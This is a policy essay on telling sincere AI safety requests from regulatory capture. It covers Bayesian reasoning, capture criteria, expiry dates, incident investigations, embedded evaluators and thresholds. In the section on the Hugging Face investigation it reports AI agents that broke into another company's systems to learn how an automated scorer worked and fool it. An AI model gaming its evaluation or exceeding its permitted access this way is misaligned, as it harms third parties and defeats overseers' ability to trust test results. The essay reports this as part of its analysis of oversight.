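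In 2026 the US government gained an early look at some models and, for a few weeks, a say over who could use them. None of this came close to enabling a coup, and the government gave up that say after Congress, customers and the companies objected. They could object because Anthropic published the directive's contents within hours. If both sides had kept the letter secret, as companies usually do with such letters, the public would have known only that two popular models had stopped working.

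## How can exploitation be told apart from a sincere safety response?

Sincere and opportunistic actors can make the same request, so the request alone is weak evidence of motive. In June 2026, officials who were afraid of Fable 5 could have sent the same letter as officials who wanted more control over Anthropic. Similarly, a developer may ask for stricter rules after an incident because it is alarmed or because it sees a chance to burden its competitors.

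### What a request reveals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives, shows how little. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or opportunistic. After an incident, 80 percent of sincere companies would ask for stricter rules, and so would 90 percent of opportunistic ones. (These figures are illustrative, as are the others in this example.) Once the company asks, the probability that it is opportunistic is

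0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.53

The observer's suspicion rises from 50 percent to only 53 percent, because both kinds of company usually make the request.

A costly commitment is much better evidence. Suppose 60 percent of sincere companies would accept one, but only 10 percent of opportunists. Starting again from even odds, an observer who sees the commitment should put the probability of opportunism at

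0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

If the company refuses, the probability rises to 69 percent.

A commitment is evidence of sincerity only if an opportunist would avoid making it. OpenAI said in a statement quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez that its new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". But its agents had just broken into another company, so even an opportunist in its position might have adopted them. Il Foglio raised a similar objection to Anthropic's promise to admit evaluators, arguing that the promise becomes an advantage if governments then require the same of rivals. If half of all opportunists would make such a promise for that reason, the promise lowers the probability of opportunism only to 45 percent.

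A sincere company may also have good reasons to want rules that bind others. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer of general-purpose AI and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. When a regulator sets suitable standards for both, each can rely on the other to do its part, and the product can become safer and perform better than with no rules. Weak rules for the specialist alone can make the product less safe. The model is therefore a reason to be wary of requests to regulate uses of AI but not its developer.

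Real companies don't divide neatly into sincere and opportunistic ones, and as Kimura said of OpenAI's request, a rule can help the company that asks for it and still be needed. We therefore can't judge whether a rule is worth having from the probability that the company asking for it is being opportunistic.

### A standard of proof for capture

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, argue that scholars and commentators diagnose capture far too easily. They compare a typical accusation to a murder case in which neighbours heard the victim arguing with his son a few days earlier. The argument makes the son a suspect, but no court would convict him on that evidence. They propose that anyone who alleges capture should show three things:

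- *An account of the public interest* that is specific enough for evidence or argument to prove it wrong.
- *A shift in policy* away from that interest and towards the industry's.
- *Action by the industry, intended to cause the shift*, and effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

Much of the older research fails to show the third. Stigler thought economists should infer a law's purpose from its effects. But the economist Roger Noll, whom Carpenter and Moss quote, pointed out that every regulation makes some people richer and others poorer, so a researcher who looks for winners will always find some.

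A firm's acceptance of a rule can be misleading evidence that it wants the rule to keep out competitors. In 1992, the economist Kip Viscusi observed that large textile firms had stopped asking for changes to the cotton dust standard once they complied with it, and inferred that they valued it as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the standard might have survived because the public supported it, or because American institutions make any law hard to change. They say the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new trunk airlines out for decades, probably comes closest of any American case to meeting their criteria, but that proof that the industry helped cause the policy remains elusive.

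Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, an industry has made a regulation less useful, but the public is still better off with it than without it. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished the regulation or replaced it entirely. Capture can also weaken rules, which Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture. They think most of the alarm in recent decades has been about this kind. Boeing's exemption would count as corrosive capture if someone proved the intent.

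Proving intent is the hardest part. Carpenter and Moss call something regulatory capture only if an industry knowingly pushes policy away from the public interest, so a company that sincerely believes its privilege is good for everyone doesn't meet their standard. Krueger found that most rent-seekers don't think of themselves as rent-seekers, which suggests that this standard would miss many harmful privileges. It would also miss the clause that protected Eli Lilly from vaccine lawsuits, because nobody has shown who wrote it. Carpenter and Moss accept that they may miss some real cases, but consider false accusations the more common mistake.

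The public interest is also hard to define. Carpenter suggested in ProMarket looking for it in the laws Congress has passed. This works reasonably well for drugs or aircraft, where Congress has stated its aims in detail, but much less well for frontier AI, where Congress is still deciding what to require. *Regulatory Capture's Self‐Serving Application* concludes that scholars have not found an objective test of capture because the usual definitions depend on value judgements.

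The standard works best for judging a policy that has existed for years. Carpenter and Moss define capture as something that happens "consistently or repeatedly", but an incident may produce a single exemption. A legislator considering an antitrust waiver also has to decide before there is any policy shift to measure.

### Is AI safety especially open to capture?

*AI safety and regulatory capture* (Metcalf, 2025, AI & Society) argues that the field has enormous potential for capture. Citing Metcalf, *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) gives three reasons for this: the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than regulators do, and a few companies hold most of the resources. The Hugging Face incident is an example of the gap in knowledge, since OpenAI staff had seen some of the agents' behaviour about two months before the public heard of it.

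These are reasons to expect capture, but they don't show that it has happened. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, by researchers at AIAL, an AI accountability group in Dublin, describes 27 patterns of corporate influence. The researchers found 249 cases of these patterns in 100 articles published around four events between 2023 and 2025, including the negotiations over the European Union's AI Act. This is useful evidence of how companies try to influence policy. But an article can report such an attempt without showing that the policy changed or that the company changed it, so most of what Carpenter and Moss's standard requires has yet to be shown.

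*Reverse regulatory capture*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, argues that companies can also use the accusation of regulatory capture to avoid regulation. It recommends being equally sceptical of companies that ask for rules and companies that oppose them. On this view, LeCun's accusation against Anthropic in November 2025 deserved the same scrutiny as Anthropic's report.

Some evidence suggests that opposition to rules is the more common problem. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues against a central AI regulator, but acknowledges that technology companies have seldom lobbied for regulatory moats in recent decades. It treats lobbying by other groups whose income AI threatens, such as lawyers and the healthcare industry, as a greater concern. The experts interviewed for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and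 colleagues, 2024) mainly feared that capture would leave AI rules absent, weak or skewed towards some goals at the expense of others.

Both works predate OpenAI's request for stricter duties in California, so the pattern may be changing. Metcalf's warning is still compatible with the reply, because the conditions that help a company obtain a rule against its rivals also help it block a rule against itself.

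### Five questions to ask about a request

Since proof of intent is rarely available in time, it is more practical to examine the request. Five questions help.

One test is whether the remedy addresses the cause that investigators found. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that the July attack triggered no duty under California's law, but that OpenAI disclosed it anyway. OpenAI asked for monitoring of conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That definition may fit the July attack too closely, because an agent that destroyed another company's files without exposing them might fall outside it.

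Wanting the remedy before the incident is only weak evidence that a company or agency is acting in bad faith. It is more revealing if a company's position changed when its interests did, and the LessWrong essay suggests looking for statements from before the company could profit.

In June 2026 Amodei proposed mandatory testing by outside experts and a government power to block dangerous models, modelled on aviation safety. He wrote that stricter measures might become necessary later, but added, "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". By September he wanted developers to slow down together. The July incident could explain the change, but Anthropic also had more revenue to protect by then. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in August.

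OpenAI's reversal was also less complete than it looked. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* notes that OpenAI's 2025 letter to Governor Newsom never mentioned SB 53 by name. In the letter, OpenAI asked California to align its rules with federal and international ones, so the newspaper calls the later request a change of emphasis rather than a reversal.

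A request deserves more suspicion when the company that makes it gains and others lose. The consumers in *Buist v. Anthropic* say that the burden of a slowdown would fall on them, because the products they subscribe to would improve more slowly (Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026)). Legislators, regulators and smaller companies have asked whether a waiver would strengthen the largest developers, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*. But a company that also loses something isn't necessarily sincere, because by the logic of raising rivals' costs, it can still benefit if its rivals lose more.

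One test is whether something narrower than an exemption would work. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the antitrust experts who discussed safety cooperation opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for sharing warnings, but Miller describes Amodei's request as a waiver to discuss joint limits on the pace of development, which carries far more legal risk than sharing warnings does.

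Whether a measure expires matters most when it grants a privilege. A duty to monitor dangerous models should last as long as the danger does, but a company that needs an exemption to get through an emergency should be able to accept an end date. If it insists on a permanent exemption, it has to explain why it will always need one.

The table applies these questions to two historical cases and two from 2026.

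| Question | Radio Act of 1912 (limits on private stations) | 737 MAX exemption | OpenAI's SB 53 request | Antitrust waiver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it address the cause? | No, the nearest ship's only operator had gone to bed | No, but the conditions attached to it do | Mostly | Partly, since warnings might help but the lapse was OpenAI's |
| Did anyone want it before? | Yes, the Navy | Yes, earlier MAX versions had the same exemption | No, OpenAI lobbied against the law | Anthropic had raised a joint pause |
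| Who bears the cost? | Mainly amateurs | Passengers and crews, if risk is higher | Large developers, including OpenAI | Customers and possibly smaller rivals |
| Would something narrower do? | Probably, with fewer reserved wavelengths | Possibly, since a senator proposed an end date | Not obviously | Yes for sharing warnings, perhaps not for a slowdown |
| Does it expire? | No, but Congress replaced it in 1927 | No | No end date reported | No end date reported |

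The limits on private radio stations and Boeing's exemption look least like sincere safety responses. In both cases, other measures dealt more directly with what had gone wrong, and the privilege was attached to those measures or passed alongside them. OpenAI's request looks most sincere, but it is less convincing given the company's later support for a federal draft that would have overridden SB 53. A company's requests need to be judged together, because one can undo the effect of another.

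The waiver is hard to judge because people use the word to mean different things. A waiver for sharing warnings about dangerous agents would do fairly well on most of the questions. A waiver for limiting training would harm customers more, and the case for it rests more on Amodei's forecast than on the July incident.

The answers can be related, so counting each as separate evidence can overstate the case for opportunism. For example, a proposal that predates an incident is also less likely to fit the incident's cause and more likely to be broader than necessary. If three answers are each twice as likely to come from an opportunist as from a sincere company, and they are independent, they raise the odds of opportunism from even to eight to one, or 89 percent. If all three reflect the single fact that the proposal came first, the odds rise only to two to one, or 67 percent.

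### The cost of too much suspicion

Someone who rejects every request that would benefit a company will also reject rules that people need. The *Washington Examiner* came close to doing this in *Anthropic Armageddon*, whose subtitle says that Amodei's "doomsday fears conveniently crush his competition". The article quotes his warning in June that the most powerful AI might one day need stricter regulation. Whether he is right depends on what AI systems can do, and Anthropic's profits are not evidence about that either way.

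David Sacks made a more substantial objection, also reported by Kahn, that an AI regulator would create long queues for approval and put the United States behind China. Kahn replied that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. Large chains probably comply more easily than small restaurants, but the public is still better off with the rules. The comparison is too favorable to AI regulation in one respect. Training a frontier model costs far more than opening a restaurant, so AI has fewer competitors to begin with, and high compliance costs could do more damage.

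Kahn's argument is still sound, and Carpenter and Moss make the same argument about weak capture. Suppose, with invented figures, that a monitoring rule prevents $5 billion of damage a year and costs customers $2 billion in higher prices, half of which goes to established developers as rent. Customers have good reason to resent that $1 billion. But if legislators repealed the rule to eliminate the rent, the public would be $3 billion a year worse off.

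California's AI safety law, SB 53, was too narrow to cover the July attack, so the public learned of OpenAI's role because the company chose to disclose it. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in 2025, a year after vetoing a broader bill, SB 1047. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, who sponsored both bills, considers the narrower approach a mistake. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, so suspicion of large developers does not explain the veto. Nobody knows whether SB 1047 would have prevented the attack.

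One can refuse a privilege and still act on the warning that came with it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse but propose a way for developers to hold safety talks without the exemption.

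## Which safeguards make incidents harder to exploit?

Motives are hard to prove, so a government may do better to limit what anyone can gain from an incident. It can decide in advance how long emergency measures last, who investigates, which companies a rule covers and how to challenge a decision. Legislators won't know then which company will cause the next incident or want a favour after it, so they will find it harder to tailor the rules to a particular company.

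### Expiry dates

How much an expiry date achieves depends on who has to agree to a renewal.

Under the US National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which takes little more than a published notice. President Carter declared an emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. Congress can pass a resolution to end an emergency, but the president can veto it. In 2019 both chambers voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution and the emergency continued.

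Expiry dates in the Patriot Act, the surveillance law that followed the September 11 attacks, eventually limited the government, but it took more than 18 years and a leak. Congress set 16 provisions to expire at the end of 2005 unless it renewed them, then made 14 permanent in 2006. It repeatedly extended the other two, along with a related power from 2004. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was using one of these powers to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress let the powers lapse briefly in June 2015 and restored them with a ban on bulk collection. They expired in March 2020, when the House and Senate could not agree on another extension.

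In *The Emergency Constitution*, the law professor Bruce Ackerman (2004) proposed making emergency powers harder to renew each time. His scheme was for the aftermath of terrorist attacks, when a government may detain people without the evidence it normally needs. The executive could act alone for one week, or two if the legislature was not in session. After that, extending the emergency would require increasingly large majorities in the legislature. The table shows how many votes this would take in the US House of Representatives if all 435 members voted.

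| Majority required | How long the approval lasts | Votes needed | Members who could block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 50% | Two or three months | 218 | 218 |
| 60% | Two months | 261 | 175 |
| 70% | Two months | 305 | 131 |
| 80% | Two months at a time | 348 | 88 |

After the first vote, a government would usually need support from the opposition. Ackerman expected this to restrain the executive from the start, since a president who will need those votes later has a reason to use the powers cautiously. He also saw that needing the votes would tempt the executive to hide abuses. His scheme therefore gives opposition parties a majority on the oversight committees, which get immediate access to all documents.

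Ackerman contrasts this with two simpler designs. Israel's parliament can renew a one-year state of emergency by simple majority as often as it likes, and when he wrote, the country had been in one since its creation. Poland's constitution allows 90 days and one 60-day extension. He thought officials would be tempted to break the law if the danger outlasted a fixed limit like this. He wrote in The American Prospect that he had "no stake" in the exact percentages of his own design.

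His scheme might work less well for private privileges. A company with a valuable exemption can afford to lobby at every renewal, while the customers who pay for the exemption have little reason to notice when it is up for renewal. Requiring a large majority makes that lobbying harder, because the company must win over most of its opponents. But the members who can block a renewal could demand unrelated favours in return for their votes.

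Even a simple end date could have given Congress more leverage over Boeing's 737 MAX exemption. The deadline Senator Wicker proposed would have passed nearly two years before the FAA certified either jet, so Boeing would have had to ask Congress again and explain the delay. Congress might well have agreed, since airlines were still waiting for the aircraft, but it could have demanded more in return.

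### Finding causes without assigning blame

Expiry dates are more useful if legislators know what caused the incident by the time they vote. In American aviation, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which is independent of the regulator, determines the probable cause of an accident and recommends changes, but it can't write safety rules or fine anyone. Its investigations do not assign blame or legal liability, and federal law bars people who sue for damages from using the board's accident reports as evidence, so companies have less to fear from cooperating.

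The board needs that cooperation because the manufacturer and the airline often know the aircraft best. The board lets them join the investigation as "parties", along with groups such as pilots' unions, but excludes lawyers and insurers. The parties help gather facts and may propose findings, but the board's staff write the analysis and its members decide the cause.

Parties to a US National Transportation Safety Board investigation may not release information about it without the board's approval. This limits their efforts to shape how the incident is understood while the facts are still uncertain. The board enforced this rule in 2018 by removing Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash after the company published details. In 2024 it cut off Boeing's access to information about a panel that had blown out of a 737 MAX 9, because the company had discussed the investigation with reporters.

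By the National Transportation Safety Board's own count, regulators and companies have adopted more than 80 percent of its recommendations. Flying has become much safer since Congress created the board in the 1960s, though better engines, radar and training make it hard to say how much of this is due to the investigations. Regulators can still ignore a recommendation, a manufacturer that supplies much of the expertise can try to steer the inquiry, and a final report often takes more than a year.

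### Who investigated the Hugging Face attack?

AI has no equivalent of the NTSB. METR, a non-profit that studies whether developers are likely to lose control of their AI agents, proposed a partial substitute in late July 2026, days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. It wanted developers to keep systematic records of such incidents and to have independent researchers lead, or at least review, investigations of the worst ones, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

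METR's investigators would find out which models were involved, what safeguards were active and whether the agents had tried to deceive anyone. They would then look for the cause in the models' training and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would remove it. They would need to run the models, read complete transcripts, search the training data and interview staff. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggested narrower early inquiries to establish basic facts.

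OpenAI soon let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, investigate on its premises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) sets out the terms. OpenAI planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice, for six days in total, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out. It gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

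METR found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many reports had said that they did it to steal the answers to their test, but they had already worked out how to produce those. Better protection of the answers would therefore not have removed the reason for the break-in.

OpenAI chose what the independent researchers could investigate. It limited them to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out earlier incidents during training, and it excluded its own investigation and planned fixes. The researchers therefore studied how the agents behaved, which could be relevant to every developer, but not why OpenAI had failed to stop them. OpenAI investigated that question itself, with help from advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Forlini (2026)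 noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it had given the agents.

OpenAI could also redact anything that was not already public. METR said the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report noted otherwise. It stood by those conclusions, but disclosed that worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future had affected some of its decisions during drafting and editing. An NTSB investigator doesn't have this worry, because an airline can't refuse the next investigation.

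A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, praised the researchers but criticised OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" while taking credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted "NTSB-level access and editorial independence" for serious incidents, and wanted the law to require it if companies would not agree. This criticism of the terms seems fair, though OpenAI had no legal duty to give anyone access and shared far more than companies usually do after a security failure.

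### Evaluators inside the companies

An investigator who arrives after an incident depends on what the company kept and chooses to show. Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer before anything goes wrong, ideally with the same access as employees. They could reduce the company's head start over the public and check its claim that a model is too dangerous to release. In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

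Some evidence suggests that giving outside researchers access helps. METR reports that earlier in 2026 one of its researchers spent three weeks testing the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several new vulnerabilities. This is a large change from METR's early work on GPT-4 and Claude. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR said that nobody should call that work an audit, because METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies.

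Anthropic gave six METR staff office space, company computers and access to internal systems in October. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Anthropic also said an evaluator needs expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish. The comparison makes the arrangement look better than it is, because banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners, while Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* points out that AI companies choose their own evaluators.

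Embedded evaluators may also depend financially on the developer they assess. Anthropic directly pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture seems to meet neither that standard nor Anthropic's own condition of financial independence.

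METR says it is funded by donations and has taken no money from AI companies, although they give it large amounts of free model use. It refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European Union's AI Office. The American Conservative alleges that METR also receives money from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. METR's published list of supporters does not name Open Philanthropy, but the list is incomplete. Even if the allegation is right, a foundation grant gives Anthropic much less leverage over METR than a contract Anthropic could cancel.

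Control over publication has caused the most open conflict. Amodei had promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports. The companies feared that evaluators would reveal trade secrets. That fear is reasonable, but readers may need to know how a company trained a model in order to judge the model's risks.

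Under the agreement that followed, Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Newer evaluators such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but concluded that they fell well short of Sam Altman's promise of employee-level access. Apollo Research has a team of six for four months and can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. METR will study one large training run. Transluce has six weeks and may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. That restriction weakens the safeguard for the models with the most exclusive access,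 because outsiders have no other way to check claims about them.

A developer can decline to renew a short agreement, and it can dismiss staff who talk to evaluators. OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn, saying they had violated its policy on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. One of the two also said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak to outsiders.

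A public body could assign evaluators to developers and pay the evaluators from a levy on the whole industry. Developers would still fund the work, but none could reward a favourable report with another contract. Independent evaluators would still find it difficult to make sure that test results reveal much outside the specific settings of the test, a problem Alex Mallen of Redwood Research described to NPR.

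### Thresholds that spare small firms

Monitoring and outside evaluation cost money, so requiring them could create a barrier to entry. California's SB 53 limits that risk with its $500 million revenue threshold. The threshold includes affiliates' revenue, which prevents a large company from avoiding the requirements by moving its AI work into a small subsidiary.

Revenue is a better measure of what a company can afford than of how dangerous its models are. A laboratory with billions from investors but no product yet could train a very capable model and stay below a revenue threshold. The European Union's AI Act instead presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. This test would cover that laboratory, but it will miss more models as developers learn to achieve the same results with less computing.

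A sharp threshold can also discourage growth. Suppose, with invented figures, that compliance costs $50 million a year and a company keeps 20 percent of each additional dollar of revenue as profit. A company just below a threshold of $500 million in annual revenue would have to grow to about $750 million before its extra profit covered the cost. It might prefer to stay small or sell itself to a larger competitor. Phasing in the duties between two revenue levels would reduce this problem.

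There are so few frontier developers that legislators can predict which ones a given threshold would cover. They can set it just above a favoured company or just below its rival. The cut-off date in Boeing's exemption worked similarly. The American Conservative finds a precedent in Gerard Swope's 1931 plan, which he tried to limit to firms with at least 50 employees. The comparison is only partly convincing, because small firms left out of a cartel can undercut its prices.

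Asking legislators to justify the figure publicly and review it regularly makes manipulation easier to spot. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year from 2027, but only the legislature can change them.

### Published criteria and a right of appeal

Thresholds in a statute are at least public, whereas the one in the June 2026 order is classified. The European Union's AI Act, which RUSI contrasts with that order, also publicly sets out how officials may examine a model.

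Article 91 of the Act lets European officials demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. They must state the legal basis and purpose of the request, specify what they need and set a deadline. Article 92 lets them evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if they need to investigate systemic risks. They can require access to the model and appoint independent experts. A developer that refuses risks a fine, which it can challenge in the EU's Court of Justice. A developer can also argue that its model poses no systemic risk even if training it exceeded the Act's computing threshold.

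A developer can't publicly make a comparable argument about a classified standard. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed list of dangerous cyber abilities might help attackers. But officials could keep the test questions secret and still publish who decides, how long a decision takes and what reasons the decision-makers must give.

Powers can be vague even when they are published. RUSI notes that the EU's Code of Practice does not define the "appropriate access" that developers should give outside evaluators, and that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because it is a regulator.

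Neither system does much to help a security firm or hospital when a developer denies it access to a restricted model. Articles 91 and 92 cover only the government's access. The CREATES Act is a better precedent, because it lets a generic drug maker prove to a regulator that it can handle a dangerous drug safely, then sue if the manufacturer still refuses to sell. An AI version could require developers to publish their security conditions, and applicants who meet them could appeal a refusal to an independent body. The body would have to decide quickly. The Commerce Department's restrictions on Anthropic lasted 18 days, less time than most courts would have needed to decide whether they were lawful.

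### What safeguards cost in a real emergency

Limits on emergency powers can also do harm. When Elixir Sulfanilamide began killing patients in 1937, the FDA had no power to remove a medicine from sale for being unsafe. It could seize the product only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it did not. If the maker had called it a solution, the agency would have had no legal ground to seize the remaining bottles.

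Waiting for a complete investigation can be just as dangerous. After the first 737 MAX crash in October 2018, the FAA warned pilots but let the jets keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. That December, an internal FAA analysis estimated that the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. A second crash killed 157 people in March 2019, seven months before Indonesian investigators published their final report on the first.

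Delaying a privilege usually does less harm than delaying a grounding or a recall. But in April 2020, hospitals short of masks could not have waited four months for the closely supervised antitrust agreement.

It can make sense to grant an antitrust waiver before a danger has been investigated and let it expire when the investigators report. Suppose, with invented figures, that a waiver prevents $1 billion of damage a month if the danger is real, and costs customers $200 million a month either way. If officials think there is a 50 percent chance that the danger is real, the expected net benefit is $300 million a month, so waiting three months for an investigation would forgo $900 million. If the investigation then lowers the chance to 10 percent, keeping the waiver would lose an expected $100 million a month.

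The investigation might instead raise the chance to 90 percent. The waiver would then be worth $700 million a month, and 88 members of the House could end it under Ackerman's strictest rule.
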